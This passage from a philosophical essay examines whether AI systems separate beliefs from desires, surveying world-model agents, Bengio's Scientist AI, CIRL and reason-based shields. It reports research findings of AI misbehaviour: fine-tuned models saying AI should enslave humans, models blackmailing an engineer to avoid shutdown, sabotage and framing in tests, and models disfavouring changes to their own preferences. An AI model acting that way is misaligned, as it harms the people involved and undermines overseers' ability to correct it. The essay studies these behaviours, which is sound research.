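We can test for separation directly by changing a model's desires and seeing whether its beliefs change too. A rough version of this test is to ask a language model to persuade a friend to buy a certain car, and then to talk her out of it. The model will use much of the same knowledge about the car's price and fuel consumption in both cases. To this extent, its behaviour is Humean, with the user supplying the desire.

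However, the model may have learned to want to obey the prompt, and its commitment to doing so varies. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models use their abilities to pursue the goal they are given. Models also differ in how long they stay with a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes an experiment on whether they keep pursuing one goal when they should switch to another. GPT-5 was more persistent than people, while Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched too often. Too much persistence looks like a mild failure of the devaluation test, but it may instead reflect a fault in the model's beliefs, if the model failed to notice that another goal had become the better choice.

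Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's preferences more permanently. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens, using profiles based on US census data, and trained a model to share the assembly's preferences. The model became less politically biased even in situations that weren't in the training examples, so it had evidently learned something more general than a list of answers.

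We could test whether this kind of training changes desires and leaves beliefs alone by asking the model, before and after training, how likely each candidate is to win. If its probabilities stay the same, its opinion of each candidate changes, and its opinion of a party win becomes the average of its new opinions of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities, then it has behaved like an agent with a new U and the old P. If its probabilities rise for the candidates it now prefers, the training has changed its beliefs as well as its desires.

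Narrow training can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The same kind of training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

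If each of the model's desires were stored separately in the weights, training it to write bad code should have changed only one of them. The experiment is therefore evidence against separation between desires. Its implications for the separation of desires from beliefs are less clear. The model may have acquired a general desire to do harm, or it may have come to expect that the assistant in these conversations is a malicious character and answered as that character would. In the second case, the expectation would also have motivated the malicious answers, so it seems very much like a besire.

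Mazeika and colleagues found a hint that models might object to such changes. Larger models tended to give lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when the reversal was large. Hibbard's proof would lead us to expect this. But the researchers asked about imaginary futures, and they say their results don't show that present models actively resist being changed.

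### Agents that write down what they want

Some systems store their beliefs and desires as text that anyone can read. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with plain-English files that record what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a written biography that includes some goals, and a growing list of memories. A program selects the relevant memories and passes them to a language model, which writes a plan for the day.

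One inhabitant's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting everyone, asked them what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentence recording this goal is the best candidate for the agent's desire, and the sentences recording its observations are the best candidates for its beliefs. As with Anscombe's two lists, the system's use of the sentences distinguishes the two kinds.

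They argue that the agent desires a party on most theories of belief and desire. It does if desiring a party means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about, given one's beliefs. The same is true if having beliefs and desires means being easy to interpret as having them, as Davidson and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought, because it would be hard to explain what those conversations had in common without mentioning the party. Even Sinhababu's idea that desires direct attention seems to apply, because the agents consider their goals when deciding which new observations to attend to.

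Sinhababu also thinks that desires bring pleasure and displeasure, which language agents may not feel. Some philosophers define desire as a disposition to feel pleasure when we seem to get what we want. If language agents have no conscious experiences, they have no desires in this sense. Eric Schwitzgebel similarly thinks that belief involves dispositions to have experiences as well as to act, but he allows borderline cases, and a language agent might be one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that an agent could act from duty without any pleasure and still have a desire. That seems possible, although Hume would have suspected that a calm passion was moving such an agent.

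Another worry is that easy interpretation is too weak a standard. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), by jbkjr, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that we may be able to use a system's supposed beliefs and desires to predict its behavior very well in situations we have seen, yet have no reason to expect those predictions to hold in new ones. Jbkjr replied that a good interpretation would have to cover new situations too, and accepted that we could justify it only with assumptions about how the system works inside. An inhabitant of Smallville might plan its party as a devoted host would, but behave quite differently in a situation its makers never imagined.

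The model's inner workings are also the weak point in treating the files as the agent's beliefs and desires. The sentences in the files have no effect until a language model processes them, and that model has its own knowledge and tendencies from training. If someone wrote into an agent's biography that it wanted to poison its guests, the model might well refuse to plan this. If someone added a memory that the town was on the moon, the model might respond as if this were a joke. The agent may therefore have a second set of beliefs and desires in the model's weights, where they are not labelled as they are in the files.

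The files at least make the devaluation test easy to run. We can delete the sentence about the party, leave every memory in place, and restart the agent. If it stops inviting people, the sentence functioned as a desire. If it keeps inviting them, it may be inferring from its memories of earlier invitations that there is a party to plan, and we could delete those too. If it still invited people after that, the idea would have to come from the weights.

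## Designs that keep, drop or replace the desire component (2016 to the present)

An engineer designing a machine can choose what role desire plays in it, even if nobody can yet say where desires are located in a trained network. She can give the machine a separate desire, leave desire out, make desire follow the machine's beliefs about what is good, or have the machine act on reasons. Researchers have worked on all four designs, which differ in whether a machine that knew what people value would also care about it.

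### A cost that training cannot change

The computer scientist Yann LeCun kept the desire component in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which describes a machine with several modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes a series of actions, and a world model predicts the states they would lead to. A cost module scores those states, and the actor looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

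Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the cost as a single number for the machine's discomfort. It is the sum of two parts:

C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*)

IC is the intrinsic cost, the discomfort of being in state *s* now, for example because the machine is damaged. Engineers wire it in, and training can't change it. TC is the critic, which learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut across a wet floor. Crossing causes no immediate discomfort, but the critic has learned from several falls to predict a cost of 4. Going round has a cost of 1 for the effort, so the robot goes round.

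The intrinsic cost works like one of Hume's basic desires. The critic mixes desire with belief, as action values do, so it would adjust slowly if the engineers changed the intrinsic cost.

According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. The robot can therefore learn to avoid cruelty, but only to the extent that it expects cruelty to cause it discomfort. If its intrinsic cost rises by 5 whenever it hears someone cry, it will soon stop insulting people to their faces. When it considers posting an insulting letter, its world model may correctly predict that the reader will cry, but the predicted cost is 0 because the robot won't hear her.

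The engineers could make the cost function depend on how the reader is doing, as Hibbard proposed, but like him they would have to specify that function before the machine has learned a model of people. Until someone solves this problem, this kind of machine could understand human values very well without caring about any of them.

By late 2026, researchers had made much more progress on the world model than on the cost. LeWorldModel, which LeCun and four colleagues presented that year, learns to predict from raw pixels. In September, *LePlanner* (2026) proposed a controller for learned world models, and *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) dealt with the capacity of their internal representations. The user usually gives such planners a goal, such as a picture of the desired result, and they look for actions whose predicted result resembles it. That goal lasts for one task.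 A permanent intrinsic cost that covers what people value is still only a proposal.

### Predicting without wanting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no desire component. It would answer questions about the world but have no goals, and it could affect the world only through its answers. They think an agent must have intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world to be dangerous. By their definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing.

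The system's world model generates theories to explain the data and, like AIXI's, gives more weight to short ones that fit well. Its inference machine then averages over the theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Bengio and colleagues expect the penalty for length to count against theories that contain a hidden goal, because describing the goal takes extra bits.

Most of the available data is text by people with their own goals, and a system that learned to imitate the text might pick up those goals too. The researchers therefore plan to attach each claim to its source. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A system trained on the raw text would learn to repeat them, whereas one trained on sentences such as "so-and-so wrote that the Earth is flat" would learn more about the people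 who make such claims and would still have to infer the shape of the Earth from all its evidence.

Training must also ignore whatever happens as a result of the system's answers, so that it cannot learn to choose answers for their effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

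chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of error before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000. The theorem is simple algebra, so the strength of the guarantee depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues offer plausible arguments for this rather than measurements. They argue that R is small because causing a disaster would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training selects for such errors.

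### How goals could come back

Even a perfectly accurate predictor may have to choose what to report. Suppose people ask it how likely a bank is to fail. If it announces 0.9, depositors panic and the bank fails with probability 0.9. If it announces 0.1, they stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.1. Both answers are accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to give.

Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor answer only hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced 0.9. A separate program then chooses between the self-fulfilling answers using criteria that people have written and can inspect. This is a good solution, but it moves the preference to another part of the system without removing it, because someone still has to want the bank to survive.

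The same is true of the guardrail, a check that withholds dangerous answers. It compares the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it says nothing. If answering would raise the chance of harm from 0.01 to 0.02, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70, and a system with a limit of 0.5 would refuse to answer. The predictor needs no aversion to harm, because the people who set the limit supply it.

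The system also has to choose what to compute, since it can't consider every hypothesis. In Fornasiere and colleagues' version, a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator estimates how probable they are. They think the generator can safely be biased, because a misleading argument does no harm if the estimator assesses it fairly. This seems right for the arguments the generator proposes, but a biased generator could also omit important ones. If it listed ten effects of a new drug and left out liver damage, the estimator could assess all ten correctly and still underestimate the danger.

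Bengio and colleagues also plan a component that suggests experiments, favouring those likely to be most informative. This component has a goal by their own definition, since it prefers learning more to learning less. They recognise that it might look for ways to tamper with its sources of information, and propose excluding such tampering from the experiments it may consider.

Finally, users can supply the missing desire. A program that rates chess moves only makes judgements, but it becomes a chess player if someone always plays its top-rated move. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that if we asked Scientist AI how to cure cancer, its answer might include building an agent to do so. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems confined to computation will be less intelligent and less valuable than systems that act. If so, companies will have a strong incentive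 to add the goals back.

No one had built a complete Scientist AI by late 2026. The 2026 safety argument sets requirements for attaching claims to their sources but gives no finished algorithm for this. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million and that training a full-scale system from scratch would be expensive.

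The Scientist AI is meant to know things without caring about them, which Humeans think is possible. McDowell would object that it could not really see cruelty and remain indifferent. The designers largely avoid this dispute. Their system would record that someone said "torture is wrong", but they do not promise that it would discover the moral truth. It could serve as a guardrail by knowing what people object to, and Humeans and their opponents can agree that a machine could know this without objecting to anything itself.

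### Wanting whatever is good

An engineer who wants the machine to care could make goodness itself the thing it tries to maximise, and leave it to find out what is good. Suppose that one option is either good, with a value of 10, or bad, with a value of −10, and that a safe option is certain to be worth 1. If *p* is the machine's credence that the first option is good, its expected goodness is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

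At a credence of 0.6, the option's expected goodness is 2, so the machine chooses it over the safe option. If new evidence lowers the machine's credence to 0.5, the expected goodness falls to 0 and the machine switches to the safe option. The two options have equal expected goodness at a credence of 0.55.

The machine also has a reason to ask whether the option is good, if someone could tell it for certain. It would then take the option if the answer was yes and the safe one if the answer was no. At a credence of 0.6, asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, which is 4.4 more than choosing at once.

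| Credence that the option is good | Expected goodness | Choice without asking | Most the machine would pay to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Safe option | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | Uncertain option | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | Uncertain option | 0.11 |

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues gave an influential version of this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot has to learn from what she does. If she reaches for the off switch, for instance, that is evidence that the robot is doing something bad. At first, researchers solved such games only for very small problems. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that helps people build things in the video game Minecraft without being told what they are trying to build, which is a much narrower task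 than learning what is good in general.

This machine satisfies the desire-as-expectation thesis exactly, and it looks anti-Humean because a change in its beliefs about what is good is enough to change what it pursues. But an engineer could build a malicious twin that minimises expected goodness by changing a single sign in the program. The twin takes the safe option at a credence of 0.6 and the uncertain one at 0.5, while the first machine does the opposite in each case. Their beliefs about what is good are the same, so something else must explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that the first machine has one fixed desire, to do good, and uses its beliefs to find the means.

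An opponent of Hume could reply that "choose whatever has the highest expected goodness" is a rule the machine follows, not a desire. A person who infers "the road is wet" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the road is wet" doesn't need a further belief that such reasoning is valid, and perhaps the machine doesn't need a further desire either. But a paperclip maximiser also follows a rule, so by the same argument it would have no desires at all. It seems better to say that both machines have a desire and that one of them has a better desire than the other.

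Bradley and Stefánsson point out that "good" can be read here as objectively good or as satisfying someone's desires. The mathematics is the same for both readings, but the engineer has to choose one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the second, so their robot must infer what a person wants from her behaviour. To do this it has to separate what she wants from what she believes, which is Ramsey's problem. For example, if she walks into a closed shop, she may want to be there or may not know that it is closed.

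The machine's makers gave it a desire to do what it learns is good. However, the more confident it is that an option is good, the less utility it will give up to ask first. At a credence of 0.99 it would give up at most 0.11, so if it would lose 0.5 to the delay, it would act without asking. If the option was in fact bad, the machine would do harm because of its desire to do good.

### Properties that come to matter

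A person's preferences can also change without her learning anything new. Suppose a woman always flies to see her parents because flying is quick. She has known for years that the train pollutes less. One day this starts to matter to her, and she takes the train.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List modelled such changes in papers published between 2013 and 2016. In their theory, each option has a set of properties, and only some properties motivate the agent at a given time. If P(*x*) is the set of properties of option *x* and M is the set of properties that currently motivate her, then

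she finds *x* at least as good as *y* if and only if P(*x*) ∩ M ≥ P(*y*) ∩ M

The symbol ∩ denotes the properties that belong to both sets, and ≥ is a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. The woman ranks "clean" above "quick" and "quick" above having neither. While M contains only "quick", she prefers flying to taking the train. When "clean" is added to M, she prefers the train, although neither her ranking nor her beliefs about the journeys have changed.

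Dietrich and List proved that such a ranking exists if an agent's preferences meet two conditions, given a technical assumption about which sets of properties can motivate her. First, she must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, her preference between two options must stay the same when a new property starts to motivate her, if neither option has that property.

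The theory doesn't specify what puts a property into M, so a Humean can call M a list of desires, while an opponent can say that "clean" joined M because the woman finally recognised a reason she had been ignoring. The theory models choice and isn't a finished design for a machine. A machine built on it could represent the train as cleaner without that affecting its choice until "clean" entered M.

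### A robot at a bridge

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, designed a learning agent that acts on reasons. In their example, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. If it walks into someone, that person falls into the water, and anyone in the water will drown unless the robot pulls them out.

The robot learns from rewards how to deliver the package, but a separate component, the shield, first removes any action that conflicts with the robot's moral reasons, which take the form of rules. Under one rule, the robot should wait if someone is on the bridge. Under another, it should rescue someone who is drowning. When the robot can't follow both, a ranking puts the rescue first. If the ranking doesn't settle a conflict, the robot picks one consistent set of obligations at random.

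The robot can learn these rules from a moral judge. If it pushes past someone on the bridge, the judge tells it that it should have waited because someone was there. The robot then adds or re-ranks a rule, which it can apply wherever the same fact is present. If the judge only punished it, the robot would have to work out which feature of the situation had been the problem.

The shield also gives reasons a different role from utilities. The machine with the factory by the river would do wrong for enough paperclips. No reward for a fast delivery would lead Baum's robot to take a forbidden action, because the robot compares rewards only after the shield has removed those actions.

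Baum and colleagues left testing their framework for later. As a first step, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent built on it. In the original design, the engineers still tell the robot which facts might be morally relevant and which initial actions would count as a rescue.

As long as the shield is connected, a robot that concludes it ought to rescue someone can't deliver the package instead. In this respect, the robot is closer to what McDowell had in mind than any machine with a utility function. But an engineer could disconnect the shield and leave the rules in place. The robot would then still conclude that it ought to rescue the swimmer, but it would keep walking across the bridge.

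### Teaching a language model why

Language models learn from text, so their makers can explain reasons to them directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training that explains reasons with training on examples alone. The experiments used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes did something seriously wrong in fictional tests. In one test, the model discovers that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use this to blackmail him.

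The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved well. This reduced its average rate of bad behaviour in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime from 22% to 15%. After training on new responses to the same kind of situation, with the AI also discussing its ethical reasons, the model misbehaved in about 3% of cases. The results were similar when they cut the main datasets to the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

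When trained on conversations in which a user faces a moral dilemma and the AI gives advice, the model matched the best earlier results with about 1/28 as much text, even though the user, not the AI, was tempted to do wrong. Much depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

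These results are good evidence that explanations help, but they don't isolate the effect of reasons. To get the better responses, the researchers instructed the AI to be honest, respect rules and leave final decisions to people. The model may have learned different priorities from these responses, as well as reasons for the old ones. The reasons were also part of what the AI wrote to the user, so the model might have learned to behave well by writing out reasons to do so, without having a lasting concern for anyone.

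Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution. The models that remembered its content best tended to blackmail less. This could be because knowing about values led them to care about those values, or because training on more text improved both memory and behavior separately. Adding stories about well-behaved AIs helped further, and a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers think the stories changed the model's expectations about how an AI behaves. If that is right, the model may have acted well because it predicted that an AI like itself would, much as an active inference agent lights the stove because it predicts warmth.

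Anthropic has also proposed a method that separates the two kinds of teaching. The model first reads documents that explain its principles and the reasons for them, and then learns from examples to act on them. A Humean would expect the model to need the examples in order to acquire a desire to follow the principles. An opponent would expect at least some models to start following the principles after reading the documents alone.

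### What a besire machine would need

None of these machines has a besire in the strict sense. Suppose *b* is how good a machine judges an option to be and *w* is how much it cares about goodness. The pull of the option is then

pull = *w* × *b*

The value of *w* is 1 for the machine that maximises expected goodness, −1 for its malicious twin, and 0 for a predictor that has no desires. All three can have the same *b*. A besire machine would have no separate *w*. The same state would represent the option as good and move the machine towards it, and it could not do the first without the second.

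Gregory's theory provides part of what a besire machine would need. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* compares "belief" and "desire" to two names for the same multi-purpose penknife, each drawing attention to a different blade. But Gregory allows that such a state may fail to motivate, as when a smoker wants to stop and doesn't. A besire machine would need a stronger connection between the state and motivation.

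It is hard to say in what sense the state "could not" lose its pull, because anyone who can edit the program can add a line that multiplies the pull by zero. McDowell might answer that the machine would then no longer see the option as good. If that is only a decision about how to use the word "see", it is as unhelpful as insisting that Pigden's brain-eating mantis isn't really rational. To be substantial, the claim has to mean that the machine would also lose some other ability. For example, a machine that cruelty no longer repelled might become worse at recognising new kinds of cruelty.

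A machine like that would be safer in some ways. People could find out what motivates it by finding out what it thinks is good, and could change its motives with evidence and arguments. It would also be harder to corrupt without anyone noticing. If someone trained it to stop caring about cruelty, it would start misjudging which acts were cruel, and a routine test could reveal the mistakes.

But a besire machine would be safe only if its beliefs about value were true. If it believed the world would be better with more paperclips, it would be moved to make them, and the more certain it was, the harder it would try. It might also never form beliefs about value. Like the anthropologist who predicts when the villagers will fast, it could learn what people call cruel without judging anything cruel itself, and it would then have no besire to avoid cruelty. Other motives could also outweigh its besires,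 as the desire for paperclips did in the factory example. Bostrom relied on similar possibilities in case Hume was wrong.

### Telling the two apart

We can't identify a besire machine only by watching its choices, because a machine with a fixed desire to do good will make the same ones. If both learn that a popular sport causes animals terrible pain, both will stop organising it. To tell them apart, we have to try to disconnect each machine's motives from its judgements and see what else stops working.

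| What we do | A separate desire to do good | A besire |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the machine for cruel acts until it performs them readily | It can still tell which new acts are cruel | It gets worse at telling, or comes to judge cruel acts acceptable |
| Look for an internal change that stops it avoiding cruelty | Some change does this and leaves its judgements intact | Every change that does this also damages its judgements |
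| Restore the motive without teaching it anything about cruelty | It avoids cruelty again | Its judgements recover along with the motive |

A single clean separation between the machine's judgement and its motive would show that they were distinct. Failure to find one would be weaker evidence that they were not, since both might happen to depend on the same parts of the network, or the researchers might not have tried the right change.

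The tests should use new cases, because a machine could go on reciting memorised moral verdicts after it had lost the ability to make them. Researchers should also ask separately what most people would call cruel and what is cruel, since even a machine with besires could keep the first kind of knowledge when it lost the second. And they should offer choices in which avoiding cruelty barely interferes with the machine's other goals. In one of the blackmail tests, a model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead to keep pursuing its main goal. Its moral judgement may have given it no motivation to refrain, or too little. If it also chose blackmail when an honest request would have worked equally well, the first explanation would be much more likely.
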